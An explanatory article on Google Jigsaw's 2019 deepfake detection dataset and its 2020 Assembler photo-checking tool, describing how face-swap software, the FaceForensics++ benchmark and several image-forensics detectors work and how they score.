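# Google Jigsaw's work on manipulated media: the 2019 deepfake dataset and the Assembler image checker

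## Jigsaw, early deepfakes and the FaceForensics++ benchmark, 2016 to 2019

Jigsaw is a unit of Google that builds technology against online threats such as censorship, disinformation and cyberattacks. In September 2019 Jigsaw and Google Research gave researchers about 3,000 deepfake videos for training and testing detection software. A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with a deep neural network so that it passes for real. In February 2020 Jigsaw announced Assembler, an experimental tool that helped a small group of newsrooms and fact-checkers judge whether someone had altered a photograph.

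Jigsaw began in 2010 as Google Ideas, a think tank in New York under Jared Cohen, who had worked at the US State Department. In February 2016 Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, announced its new name and role as a technology incubator. *Google's Plan To Fight 'Violent Extremism'* (Reisinger, 2016) reported that Schmidt wanted it to work on violent extremism, online censorship and digital attacks.

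Jigsaw's work with academics on detecting disinformation dates back to 2016. 9to5Google's *Jigsaw details Assembler tool for detecting manipulated images, new research publication* says Assembler began that year and describes it as a collection of detectors from various academics. VentureBeat lists the University of Maryland, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Naples Federico II among the partner universities. The Naples group also helped build FaceForensics++, the dataset and benchmark that later hosted Jigsaw's deepfake videos.

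### How the face-swap software worked

The first deepfakes appeared in late 2017, according to *Contributing Data to Deepfake Detection Research* (Dufour and Gully, 2019), and many open-source programs for making them followed. "DeepFakes" was also the name of one method that spread through online forums. Its best-known public versions were FakeApp and faceswap, a program on the code-sharing site GitHub. Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) used faceswap to make part of the *FaceForensics++* dataset and published their settings, so faceswap is a good example of how the software of those years worked.

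The program relies on autoencoders, which are neural networks with two halves. The encoder compresses a picture into a much smaller set of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from those numbers. Training adjusts the network over many pictures until the rebuilt versions closely resemble the originals. On its own, an autoencoder is of little use to a forger because it only returns a slightly blurred copy of its input.

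To put the face of Anna (the source) on Beth (the target) in a video, a forger trains two autoencoders that share one encoder. A face detector finds the face in each frame, crops it and aligns it to a standard position. The shared encoder compresses the crops of both women, and a separate decoder for each woman learns to rebuild her face from the result. Rössler and colleagues ran the training for 200,000 rounds on crops of 64 by 64 pixels, which the encoder's four layers reduced to a grid of 4 by 4. Because the encoder handles both women, it tends to capture what their faces have in common, such as the angle of the head, the shape of the open mouth and the direction of the light, while each decoder supplies the features of one person.

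To swap the faces, the program encodes Beth's face from a frame of her video and runs the result through Anna's decoder, which can produce only Anna's face. The output is Anna's face with Beth's expression and pose. The program then blends this face into the original frame by Poisson image editing, which preserves the detail inside the pasted patch while adjusting its colours to match the surrounding skin at the edge. It repeats these steps for every frame of the video.

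The method was slow because each new pair of people needed its own training. It also worked best on people who looked roughly straight at the camera. Automatic face editing depends on tracking the face, and the tracking software of the time made errors when a head turned more than 45 degrees or something covered part of the face. A 64-pixel face also loses sharpness when the program enlarges it to fit a high-definition frame. Detectors could use flaws like these to identify fakes.

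### How researchers train and measure a detector

To train a detector, researchers collect genuine and fake pictures, label each one, and feed them to a network that returns a score, say from 0 for "genuine" to 1 for "fake". After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the network to bring its scores closer to the labels. Nobody specifies which features the network should use, so it may come to rely on a soft edge along the jaw, or on a statistical pattern in the pixels that no person could see. Because a network can also memorise its examples, researchers test it on pictures kept out of the training.

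A detector might score four fakes at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four genuine videos at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If its user treats everything above 0.5 as fake, the detector catches three of the four fakes. It also wrongly flags the genuine video that scored 0.7, an error called a false positive. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive, but then the detector catches only two fakes.

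When researchers want a measure that does not depend on the threshold, they usually use the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine item. The eight videos above make 16 pairs of one fake and one genuine video, and the fake scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

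All these numbers depend on the fakes in the test. If the four fakes came from the same program as the training examples, the detector may have learned little beyond that program's quirks. To check for this, researchers run a cross-dataset test, in which they train the detector on one collection of fakes and test it on another. If the AUC in the example fell from 0.81 to about 0.5 on swaps from a different program, the detector would be useless against that program.

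### What FaceForensics++ contains

This kind of training needs many examples, and few were available in early 2018. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had released a large forensic benchmark the year before, but Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *FaceForensics* that it contained only 23 manipulated videos for which the true answer was on record. Their own dataset contained more than 500,000 altered frames made from 1,004 YouTube videos. It had no face swaps, because every fake came from Face2Face, a program that transfers one person's facial expressions to another person without changing the second person's identity.

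FaceForensics++ was the larger successor, by the same groups in Munich, Naples and Erlangen. The version they published in August 2019 starts from 1,000 YouTube videos, mostly of newsreaders, interviews and video blogs, with 509,914 frames in all. The team kept only clips of at least 280 frames in which the face was unobstructed and nearly front-facing, and checked them by hand. For the face swaps, they paired people of the same gender whose faces took up a similar area of the picture.

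Four methods then altered the videos. Two of them, DeepFakes and FaceSwap, replace the face. DeepFakes is the autoencoder method described above, and FaceSwap is an older graphics technique that fits a three-dimensional template to the source's face and renders it onto the target. The other two, Face2Face and NeuralTextures, change the expression. NeuralTextures uses a neural network to redraw the area around the mouth. Together, the four methods produced 4,000 fake videos with more than 1.8 million altered images. Each video comes with masks, images that mark which pixels the software changed, so that researchers can train a detector to locate the altered region as well as identify fakes.

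Every video comes in raw, lightly compressed and heavily compressed versions, because social networks compress uploads and compression can remove the traces of an edit. The lightly compressed version looks almost identical to the raw one. The compressed versions use the common H.264 format, with quantisation settings of 23 and 40 respectively. The team fixed a split of 720 videos for training, 140 for validation (choosing the best version of a detector during training) and 140 for the final test.

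For a separate hidden test, the team collected another 1,000 videos, altered some with the same four methods, resized and compressed the videos in undisclosed ways, and picked one difficult frame from each. The answers stay on the team's server. Researchers can submit their detector's results for scoring at most once every two weeks, which stops them from tuning a detector to the test by trial and error.

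### How detectors and people scored

Rössler and colleagues trained several detectors on all four manipulation methods at once. XceptionNet, a general image-recognition network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, performed best. MesoNet is a smaller network designed to detect tampered faces. The oldest approach uses hand-designed statistics of neighbouring pixels, a technique borrowed from the detection of messages hidden in images. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts in the published version of the paper, with the team's human observers in the last row.

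| | Raw | Light compression | Heavy compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet, face only | 99.26 | 95.73 | 81.00 |
| XceptionNet, whole image | 82.01 | 74.78 | 70.52 |
| MesoNet, face only | 95.23 | 83.10 | 70.47 |
| Hand-designed statistics, face only | 97.63 | 70.97 | 55.98 |
| Human observers | 68.69 | 66.57 | 58.73 |

On raw video, almost any detector works if it looks only at the face. But raw video is rare on the internet, and under heavy compression, detectors that use hand-designed statistics do little better than chance. XceptionNet holds up best, although its average score doesn't show how much more often it wrongly flags genuine images as compression increases. It flagged 0.4% of them on raw video, 4.6% with light compression and 24.7% with heavy compression.

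The 204 human observers, mostly computer science students, each judged 60 images, half of them genuine. They saw each image for two, four or six seconds before they were asked whether it was real or fake. Because these were still frames, the observers could not use odd movements or a mismatch with the sound, and someone who watches a whole video at leisure might do better. On raw images they recognised 77.6% of the DeepFakes swaps but only 32.3% of the NeuralTextures fakes. Compression reduced their success with DeepFakes only slightly, to 73.2%, but it also led them to mistake more genuine images for fakes, from 22% of the raw ones to 38% of the heavily compressed ones.

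Some accounts of FaceForensics++ may give figures from an earlier version of the paper, dated January 2019, which had 143 observers and three manipulation methods, without NeuralTextures. In that version, Rössler and colleagues reported human accuracy of 72% on raw video, 71% with light compression and 61% with heavy compression, against 99.41%, 97.53% and 85.49% for XceptionNet. The later figures are all lower, probably mainly because they include NeuralTextures, which was the hardest of the four methods for both the observers and XceptionNet to detect under heavy compression.

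The hidden test was harder still. In the published version, XceptionNet trained on heavily compressed video reached 70.10% accuracy overall. It caught 96.36% of the DeepFakes images but classified only 52.40% of the genuine images correctly, flagging the rest as fake. This was partly because the software labelled an image fake by default when it failed to track a face. The unfamiliar resizing and compression also contributed. The test used the same four manipulation methods that the detector had trained on, so it was easier than a cross-dataset test would have been.

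Training on more videos improved detection, most of all under heavy compression, where the task was hardest. With heavy compression, XceptionNet scored 60.55% after training on 10 videos, 76.01% after 300 and 81.00% on the full training set. On raw video, it scored 92.81% after training on only 10. A detector for the compressed video that people share therefore needed many fakes to train on, and presumably new ones as new manipulation methods kept appearing.

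### Google's synthetic speech as a precedent

The first fakes Google released were audio recordings. In January 2019, *Advancing research on fake audio detection* (Stanton, 2019) announced a collection of thousands of phrases from English newspaper articles, spoken by 68 synthetic voices with a variety of regional accents. Google generated the voices with its own text-to-speech models and made the recordings available to all participants in ASVspoof 2019, an independent competition to build software that tells real speech from fake and so protects systems that identify people by voice.

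Stanton gave two reasons for concern about forged recordings. Someone could use them to fool a voice lock or defame a public figure, and once people know such forgeries exist, a dishonest speaker can more credibly dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Detectors with many false positives would make the second problem worse, because the speaker could cite a false positive as technical evidence.

*ASVspoof 2019* (2019) reports that 63 research teams took part in the competition, and that more than half of them beat the two baseline systems the organisers supplied. According to Dufour and Gully, more than 150 research and industry organisations downloaded Google's recordings as part of the challenge. Google later made the recordings public.

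FaceForensics++ was a natural place for Google's video data because the company already had ties to the project. Rössler and colleagues thank Google for a Faculty Award and its researcher Chris Bregler for help with cloud computing, and Google co-sponsored the benchmark. By the time of the speech release, Google was already filming paid actors for its own set of face-swapped videos.

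## The deepfake videos of September 2019 and their use in research

Over about a year, Google and Jigsaw filmed hundreds of videos of paid, consenting actors in various scenes. They picked pairs of actors at random and used publicly available deepfake software to put one actor's face on the other's head. Dufour and Gully noted that the change could be subtle or drastic, depending on the pair. FaceForensics++ had matched people by gender and face size, so Google's random pairing probably produced more obvious mismatches.

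Everyone in the Google-Jigsaw videos was an actor who had agreed to take part, whereas the clips in FaceForensics++ come from 977 YouTube videos. *DeepfakeBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of 15 detectors, lists the rights to the Google-Jigsaw videos as cleared and those to FaceForensics++ as not cleared. But filming actors takes time and money, and Google's dataset has far fewer people in it than FaceForensics++.

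### Contents and terms of use

The dataset contains over 3,000 altered videos of 28 actors, according to the project's description, which the software index Ecosyste.ms has copied. Shiohara and Yamasaki (2022), in *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images*, tested their detector on the whole collection and counted 363 genuine videos and 3,068 fakes. It is less clear which programs made the fakes, because Dufour and Gully don't name them, the Munich group mentions only DeepFakes (the autoencoder method) on its project page, and Yan and colleagues list five methods.

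The videos come with masks of the altered region, in a file structure similar to FaceForensics++'s. The download script fetches both datasets by default, which probably helped Google's videos become a standard test.

Researchers request the script through an online form and wait for approval. The Technical University of Munich's terms of use, *FaceForensics, FaceForensics++, and DeepFakes Detection Dataset*, allow only non-commercial research and education. A researcher employed by a company must also accept the terms on the company's behalf, so a business could not use the videos to build a detector for sale. Researchers may share the data with colleagues who accept the same terms. The university can end anyone's access at any time, and it does not guarantee that the data do not infringe other people's rights.

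### Why accuracy is misleading here

The dataset has 3,068 fakes and 363 genuine videos, so a detector that calls everything fake is 89% accurate, even though it wrongly flags every genuine video. Its AUC is only 0.5, because it gives every video the same score and AUC counts a tie between a fake and a genuine video as half a win. *Cross-Branch Orthogonality for Improved Generalization in Face Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports AUC because of this bias towards the larger class, and *Rethinking Cross-Domain Evaluation for Face Forgery Detection with Semantic Fine-grained Alignment* (2026) attributes the field's preference for AUC to unbalanced datasets.

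Some papers also report average precision, which is based on the share of flagged videos that are fake. Random guessing scores about 0.89 on this dataset, so Shiohara and Yamasaki's average precision of 0.997 is less impressive than it looks. Their AUC of 0.976 is the more useful figure.

AUC doesn't depend on how common fakes are, so it doesn't show what share of a detector's warnings will be correct. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine videos. On the Google-Jigsaw dataset it would flag about 2,761 fakes and 36 genuine videos, so 99% of its warnings would be correct. In a newsroom where one video in ten is fake, the detector would have the same AUC, but it would flag 90 fakes and 90 genuine videos out of every 1,000, so half of its warnings would be wrong.

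### The problem of having only 28 faces

With 28 actors, there are 28 × 27 = 756 possible face swaps, since putting Anna's face on Beth is different from putting Beth's face on Anna. The variety is still limited, because each fake involves two of the same 28 people, and the average actor appears in about 219 fakes.

If a researcher randomly assigns 80% of the fakes to training and 20% to testing, the average actor will appear in about 175 training fakes and 44 test fakes. The detector can then do well by learning what these actors look like. For example, it might learn that Anna's face never belongs with Beth's hair, which wouldn't help it judge a video of a stranger.

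The safer approach is to divide the actors before dividing the videos. With 20 actors for training and eight for testing, there are 380 pairs within the first group and 56 within the second. The researcher has to discard the other 320 pairs (42% of the total), which mix the two groups, and can test on only eight people. Yan and colleagues point out that Google did not supply an official split.

Most researchers avoid the problem by training on FaceForensics++ and using Google's videos only as a cross-dataset test, in which all 28 actors are new to the detector. Even so, 3,431 videos of 28 people are weaker evidence than one video each of 3,431 people. A detector that mistakes one actor's beard for a sign of editing may repeat the error in every genuine video of him, and the dataset has an average of about 13 genuine videos per actor. So small differences in AUC between detectors probably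 mean little.

### How detectors scored on Google's videos

Face X-ray, which Li, Bao and colleagues described in *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* (2019), was one of the first detectors tested this way. They reasoned that face-swap programs generate faces in different ways, but that nearly all finish by blending the face into an existing picture. Cameras and compression leave a faint pattern of noise across a photograph, and the pattern changes where one picture meets another.

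Their network looks for this boundary. Let *M* be the share of a pixel that comes from the pasted face, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). The network learns to predict the value

*B* = 4*M*(1 − *M*)

for every pixel. Well inside the pasted face *M* is 1 and *B* is 0, and in the untouched background both are 0. Where the two pictures contribute equally, *M* is 0.5 and *B* reaches its maximum of 1. The result is a bright outline around a pasted face and a blank image for a genuine photograph. A second, small network turns this image into a verdict.

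This approach needs no deepfakes for training. For each genuine face, the software finds the 100 faces whose eyes, nose and mouth are in the most similar positions, picks one at random, adjusts its colours and pastes it in through a randomly distorted mask. Since the software did the pasting, the correct outline is already available.

XceptionNet, the strongest detector in the original FaceForensics++ tests, had an AUC of 0.879 on Google's videos. Face X-ray scored 0.935 after training only on its own blends and 0.954 with the FaceForensics++ fakes added. Its main weakness is wholly synthetic pictures, which have no blending boundary to find. Its AUC on FaceForensics++ also fell from 0.874 with light compression to 0.616 with heavy compression.

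Shiohara and Yamasaki took the same idea further with self-blended images, which blend a photograph with an altered copy of itself. Their software changes the colour or sharpness of one copy, resizes and shifts it slightly, and pastes it over the other through a mask of varying shape and opacity. The two faces match almost perfectly, so the network has to learn to detect fainter traces than a blend of two people would leave. Trained on these blends and the genuine FaceForensics++ videos, it reached 0.976 on Google's dataset. Shiohara and Yamasaki attributed part of the remaining error to videos in which the altered face appears beside untouched ones or is on screen only part of the time.

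Results like these are hard to compare because each team prepares the videos differently. DeepfakeBench therefore trained all 15 of its detectors on lightly compressed FaceForensics++ videos, with the same face crops and the same number of frames. Their AUCs on the Google-Jigsaw dataset ranged from 0.55 to 0.82. Plain XceptionNet had the highest, ahead of many newer designs. Face X-ray scored only 0.77, but Yan and colleagues had to rebuild it from its published description because the code was not public. All of these scores may be too high, since the team kept the version of each detector that did best on the test videos.

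### Comparison with Facebook's dataset

Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge also used people who had agreed to take part, but on a much larger scale. Yan and colleagues list 23,654 genuine videos and 104,500 fakes, with 960 people and eight methods of synthesis. An earlier preview had 5,250 videos of 66 people. Many of Facebook's videos have added noise, reduced resolution or heavier compression, to imitate what happens to a video as people share it.

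The table gives AUCs on both companies' data. The 2019 figures come from Li, Bao and colleagues, the 2022 figures from Shiohara and Yamasaki, and the 2023 figures from DeepfakeBench. The last row is for X²-DFD, a detector that produces its verdict as text. Its scores come from *Explainable Deepfake Detection with RL Enhanced Self-Blended Images* (2026).

| Detector | Google-Jigsaw | Facebook preview | Facebook main set |
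|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet, 2019 | 0.879 | 0.490 | not tested |
| Face X-ray, 2019 | 0.954 | 0.809 | not tested |
| Self-blended images, 2022 | 0.976 | 0.862 | 0.724 |
| XceptionNet, 2023 | 0.816 | 0.737 | 0.708 |
| Face X-ray, 2023 | 0.766 | 0.694 | 0.633 |
| X²-DFD, 2026 | 0.925 | 0.897 | 0.835 |

Every detector in the table does best on Google's videos and, where tested, worst on Facebook's main set. In 2019, XceptionNet seemed reasonably accurate on Google's data but did no better than guessing on Facebook's. A high score on the Google-Jigsaw dataset alone is therefore weak evidence that a detector works in general.

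Researchers still use the dataset. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025) includes it among a dozen test sets, and *Revisiting Cross-Reconstruction for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports a frame-by-frame score of 0.929 for a method from that year's CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Averaging scores across a video's frames usually gives a higher figure because some errors cancel out. X²-DFD's score, for example, rises from 0.925 to 0.957.

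Ordinary detectors still do much worse. *Lightweight Complementary-Cue Fusion for Robust Video Face Forgery Detection* (2026) compared 11 models trained on FaceForensics++ and found AUCs between 0.55 and 0.85 on Google's videos. In *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026), a new detector and the simpler network it was built on both scored about 0.82 with light compression and about 0.64 with heavy compression. The best recent results are no better than the best from 2019 to 2022, though differences in method prevent an exact ranking.

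### Tests on fakes from the internet

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on material that people had come across online. Most of it came from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit site where journalists, fact-checkers and later the general public could submit suspicious media. The team added posts that users of the social network X had flagged as possibly manipulated. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Seven people labelled it by tracing original sources, consulting published fact-checks and looking for visible signs of generation, and they excluded any item they could not classify.

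The clearest comparison is for FTCN, a detector that looks for inconsistencies between frames. Shiohara and Yamasaki measured its AUC on Google's videos at 0.944, and *FakeI2V-Bench* (2026) at 0.953. On the videos from the internet it scored 0.50, the same as guessing. StyleFlow, another video detector, fell from an average of 0.95 on four older datasets, including Google's, to 0.51. GenConViT, the best of the three freely available video detectors, fell from 0.96 to 0.63. The abstract of *Deepfake-Eval-2024* gives an average drop of 50% for video, but the average drop for these three detectors is about 41%.

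Part of the drop comes from how the team collected the material. People often submitted a video because they couldn't tell whether it was real, so the collection probably contains more hard cases than the internet does. Accuracy also varied with the type of fake. GenConViT and FTCN were 21.3% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, which generate pictures out of random noise. Accuracy was 31% lower when only some of the faces in a video were fake, and 17.4% lower when the manipulation affected something other than a face. The Google-Jigsaw dataset contains only face swaps, so researchers can't use it to test most of these cases.

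Retraining on 60% of the new material helped some detectors more than others. On the remaining videos, GenConViT reached an AUC of 0.82, FTCN 0.71 and StyleFlow 0.56. The disadvantage on diffusion videos shrank to 5.4%, which suggests that the detectors had mainly lacked examples of them. Manipulations outside the face remained difficult to detect. The best commercial video detector was right 78% of the time. Chandra and colleagues estimated from the agreement among their labellers that a trained analyst could be right at least 90% of the time.

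Training data may matter more than design for still images too. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) found that simple classifiers built on general-purpose vision models nearly matched commercial detectors on the collection's images, where the best commercial model was 82% accurate.

These results suggest that Google's videos test whether a detector can cope with new people, cameras and scenes, but are a poor test of whether it can cope with new kinds of fake. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* calls the dataset "near-domain" to FaceForensics++, meaning that the two are too alike for a demanding test. Both contain swapped faces blended into real footage, and a detector that has learned to find the seam in one can often find it in the other. A low score on Google's videos is still a bad sign, but a high score is little evidence that a detector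 can spot lip-synced speeches or fully generated scenes. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) favours tests on internet material for this reason and describes the older academic datasets as saturated, although that is true only for the strongest detectors.

### Upkeep and availability

Dufour and Gully promised in 2019 that Google would add to the dataset as deepfake technology evolved. The repository's changelog lists no later addition from Google. Its last entry, from July 2020, covers the 1,000 YouTube clips altered with FaceShifter, a newer face-swap method that works better on partly covered faces.

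The repository's files last changed in December 2022. By 2025, it had 90 unresolved issues, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / ondyari / FaceForensics*. But in January 2026, the project page of Rössler and colleagues still offered Google's videos through the same request form.

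## How Assembler examined an image, February 2020

Assembler examined still images, not video, and Jigsaw did not list the face-swapped videos of the previous September among the things that went into it. Most of Assembler's detectors looked for ordinary photo editing. Fact-checkers already had tools for this, but the tools were scattered. In his launch post, Cohen noted that the investigative group Bellingcat listed more than 25 tools and services for verifying photographs, videos and websites.

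### From upload to score

When a reporter fed a picture into Assembler, several detectors each checked it for a different kind of trace. The tool then highlighted the areas where it had found signs of editing, according to a New York Times report excerpted in beSpacific's *Tool to Help Journalists Spot Doctored Images Is Unveiled by Jigsaw*. It also showed the probability that someone had manipulated the picture. A final model, which MIT Technology Review called the "master model" and Jigsaw called the ensemble model, combined the detectors' results into one score.

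Cohen described these results as signals for journalists to combine with their own expertise. The tool was free for the newsrooms that tested it but closed to the public. Input's *Alphabet's Jigsaw unveils tool to help journalists detect doctored photos* suggested that Jigsaw wanted to keep the tool away from bad actors. That would make sense, because a forger with access could keep adjusting a picture until every detector missed the edit.

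Press reports gave different numbers of detectors. Engadget's *Alphabet's Jigsaw created a tool that detects doctored images* and Input gave seven, while *Fighting Fakes*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave six. Universities supplied five, and Jigsaw built a sixth for faces made by the image generator StyleGAN. The seventh was the ensemble model, which *Fighting Fakes* evidently did not count. Its list of the six also omits Berkeley's JPEG dimples detector.

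Jigsaw named the five academic detectors and their universities but not the papers behind them. The papers are easy to identify because their titles or methods match Jigsaw's descriptions, and Cohen thanks at least one author of each in his post.

### Maryland's colour and noise model

Jigsaw said that the University of Maryland's detector looked for strong contrast differences, unnatural boundaries and inconsistent noise. Zhou, Han and colleagues described this method in *Learning Rich Features for Image Manipulation Detection* (2018). They took a network designed to find objects in photographs and retrained it to draw boxes around altered regions.

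One half of the network analyses colour, where a pasted object may have too sharp an edge or the wrong contrast. The other half analyses grain, the faint camera noise that also helps Face X-ray find the edge of a pasted face. Filters estimate each pixel from its neighbours and subtract the estimate, which removes most of the scene and leaves the grain. The network combines the two halves position by position, so it can learn to give a sharp edge more weight where the grain also changes.

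Existing collections of doctored photographs were too small to train such a network, so the team created about 42,000 examples by automatically pasting objects from one photograph into another, then fine-tuned the network on real collections. On 160 test images from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the full network's AUC for identifying altered pixels was 0.937, compared with 0.857 for the colour half alone and 0.881 for the noise half alone. On CASIA, a collection with 921 test images, the full network's AUC was 0.795.

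A forger can weaken the colour clues by smoothing the edges of the pasted object, and compression partly masks differences in noise. The detector coped fairly well with compression. Zhou and colleagues measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged pixels that were altered with the share of altered pixels that were flagged. The score fell only from 0.722 to 0.677 when they recompressed the NIST images at a JPEG quality of 50 out of 100. But they chose the best threshold separately for each image, which a journalist could not do without already knowing which pixels were altered.

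Copy-moves were harder for this detector than splices. A forger makes a splice by pasting in part of another photograph, and a copy-move by copying one part of a photograph over another part of it, often to hide something. The copied patch therefore has the same grain and usually the same contrast as its surroundings.

### Naples's copy-move search and Splicebuster

The University of Naples Federico II supplied a detector for copy-moves. *Efficient Dense-Field Copy–Move Forgery Detection* (Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva, 2015) describes the method, which computes a short numerical description of the area around every pixel and finds the most similar area elsewhere in the picture. The offset is the distance and direction from a pixel to its match.

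In an ordinary photograph, the offsets of neighbouring pixels vary widely. But if a forger covers a bag with pavement copied from 300 pixels to its left, thousands of neighbouring pixels share that offset, and the detector marks the area.

Comparing every area with every other would take too long, since a 12-megapixel photograph has about 72 trillion pairs of pixels. Cozzolino and colleagues used PatchMatch, a search method that starts from random guesses and spreads the good ones to neighbouring pixels, because the matches for two neighbouring pixels are probably side by side too. On public test collections, their detector was at least as accurate as the best similar methods and typically much faster.

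Some quicker methods compare only distinctive points such as corners. *A PatchMatch-based Dense-field Algorithm for Video Copy-Move Detection and Localization* (2017) notes that these methods fail completely when the forger covers something with a smooth background, because the copied area may have no such points.

The descriptions in the Naples method stay the same when a forger rotates the patch. Resizing is more of a problem because methods of this type usually compare areas of a fixed size. *Shrinking the Semantic Gap* (2022) lists poor handling of scale changes as one of their two main weaknesses. Poisson editing, which face-swap programs use to blend in a face, also makes the match harder to find. In *Automatic Detection of Internal Copy-Move Forgeries in Images*, Ehret (2018) rebuilt the detector and found that a different kind of description worked better on such edits. Scenes with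 real repetition, such as a row of identical windows, could presumably cause false positives.

Naples's second detector, Splicebuster, looks for splices. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2015), in *Splicebuster*, designed it to work without training examples or information about the camera. Like the Maryland model, it starts by subtracting an estimate of each pixel to isolate the noise. Verdoliva (2020), in *Media Forensics and DeepFakes*, explains that the strength of the noise alone can easily be misleading, so the method counts how often particular combinations of neighboring noise values occur. These counts differ between cameras.

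The software assumes that the picture contains two groups of areas, one genuine and one pasted, with different typical counts. It starts with a guess at the two groups, assigns each area to the group it fits better, recalculates the typical counts and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Cozzolino and colleagues called their preliminary results on a wide range of images "very encouraging". Since the method depends on faint noise, a forger could probably hide a splice by shrinking or heavily compressing the whole picture. A copy-move leaves little difference to detect, because both areas come from the same camera.

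### Berkeley's JPEG dimples

Hany Farid and his doctoral student Shruti Agarwal, both of Berkeley, began work on JPEG dimples at Dartmouth College. A JPEG file divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block with 64 numbers, one for each of 64 patterns from smooth to finely detailed. To save space, the software divides these numbers and rounds the results. Some cameras round to the nearest whole number, while others always round down or always up.

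Agarwal and Farid (2018), in *A JPEG Corner Artifact from Directed Rounding of DCT Coefficients*, show why this matters with the values 1.2, 2.8, 7.1, 3.3, 6.7 and 8.9. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives 1, 3, 7, 3, 7 and 9, and the errors cancel out. Rounding down gives 1, 2, 7, 3, 6 and 8, which are too low by 0.5 on average. If *s* stands for the original numbers and *α* for the average error, rounding down gives approximately *s* − *α*. When the software turns the numbers back into pixels, it gets

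D⁻¹(*s* − *α*) = D⁻¹(*s*) − *αδ*,

where D⁻¹ is the conversion back to pixels and *δ* is a single spike in the top-left corner of the block. Rounding down therefore leaves one slightly dark pixel, or dimple, in the corner of every block. Rounding up leaves a slightly bright one.

The detector looks for areas where this regular pattern is missing. Retouching, resizing or pasting can all break it. Even copying a patch from one part of an image to another usually breaks it, because a patch moved by a random distance has only a 1 in 64 chance of lining up with the 8-by-8 grid. In *Photo Forensics from JPEG Dimples* (2017), Agarwal and Farid used the pattern to detect edits ranging from airbrushing to composites of several photographs.

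Many photographs have no dimples. Agarwal and Farid analysed about 40,000 unmodified pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr and found dimples in 61% of the 1,017 camera models they compared. The share of models was 91% for Apple, about a quarter for Canon and 2.5% for Kodak. A forger can also remove the pattern. Agarwal and Farid's own filter, which slightly changes some of the rounded numbers, removed detectable dimples from about 95% of 4,000 pictures with almost no visible change. A doctored picture treated this way would resemble one from a camera that never produced dimples.

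A simpler trick is to edit a picture and then photograph it on a screen or take a screenshot. Agarwal calls this a rebroadcast attack and says it can defeat many forensic methods, including those that look for dimples, because the new picture has consistent traces throughout.

### Berkeley's self-consistency model

Cameras store details such as the model, lens and focal length in each image file, in a format called EXIF. Social networks routinely delete this data, and a forger can change it. In *Fighting Fake News* (2018), Huh, Liu and colleagues trained a network to judge from the pixels alone whether two parts of a picture were likely to have had the same EXIF data. Jigsaw's description of Berkeley's second detector matches this method.

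The team trained the network on 400,000 Flickr photographs, none of them fake. The network received two patches of 128 by 128 pixels and predicted, for each of 80 EXIF fields, whether they had the same value. The free-text comment field was, surprisingly, the most predictable, partly because photo-filter apps write their names there. The team also trained the network to recognise whether someone had compressed, blurred or resized the two patches differently. A second, smaller network combined all 83 predictions into one score for how well the patches matched.

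The software took a grid of overlapping patches from each new photograph and compared every pair. A photograph with the usual 4:3 proportions gave 450 patches and 101,025 pairs. The software then grouped the patches that matched and marked the smaller group as the splice. The whole process took about 16 seconds per photograph.

Huh and colleagues scored the detector on how precisely it located altered pixels, with 1 as a perfect score. It scored 0.91 on Columbia, a collection of simple splices. On doctored pictures from the satirical site *The Onion* and a Reddit photo-editing forum, it scored 0.48, while the best of the three older techniques they tested scored 0.35. These pictures are a better guide than Columbia to how the detector would perform in a newsroom.

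The detector could miss a small splice, because the grid might skip over it. It also tended to flag overexposed skies, which are too uniformly white to carry any camera traces. It could detect a copy-move only if the forger had also processed the patch differently from the rest of the picture.

### The StyleGAN detector and later generators

StyleGAN, which Nvidia first described in late 2018, generates realistic faces of people who do not exist. The academic detectors look for pasted regions, copied patches or signs of a second camera, and a generated face has none of these because the whole picture comes from one source. Jigsaw therefore trained a separate model to distinguish StyleGAN faces from photographs of real people.

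StyleGAN builds a face by repeatedly enlarging a small grid of numbers, which can leave regular patterns in the pixels that a detector can learn. Diffusion models, which became common later, work differently and can leave different patterns, so a detector that relies on StyleGAN's patterns may score a diffusion image as genuine.

Chandra and colleagues later found that the AUC of freely available detectors was on average 45% lower on the still images in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* than on older benchmarks. Their collection also includes edited photographs, so new generators probably explain only part of the drop. Jigsaw's model covered only one generator and would presumably have needed retraining to stay useful, as the video detectors in that test did.

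### How the detectors should respond to a spliced photograph

The table shows which detectors should flag three hypothetical images, judging by how the methods work. In the first, a forger has pasted a large burning car from a picture taken with a Kodak camera into an iPhone photograph of a street protest. In the second, a forger has hidden a police officer in a protest photograph under copied pavement. The third is a StyleGAN portrait.

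| Detector | Pasted car | Copied pavement | StyleGAN portrait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and noise | Yes | Perhaps | Unlikely |
| Dense-field copy-move | No | Yes | No |
| Splicebuster | Yes | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| JPEG dimples | Yes, if the protest photograph has dimples | Probably, if it has dimples | Unlikely |
| Self-consistency | Yes | Only if the forger resized or blurred the patch | Unlikely |
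| StyleGAN detector | No | No | Yes |

The copy-move search should find nothing in the first picture because the car appears only once. A low score from that search isn't evidence that the picture is genuine, and a journalist who averaged the six scores would underestimate the risk that it was manipulated.

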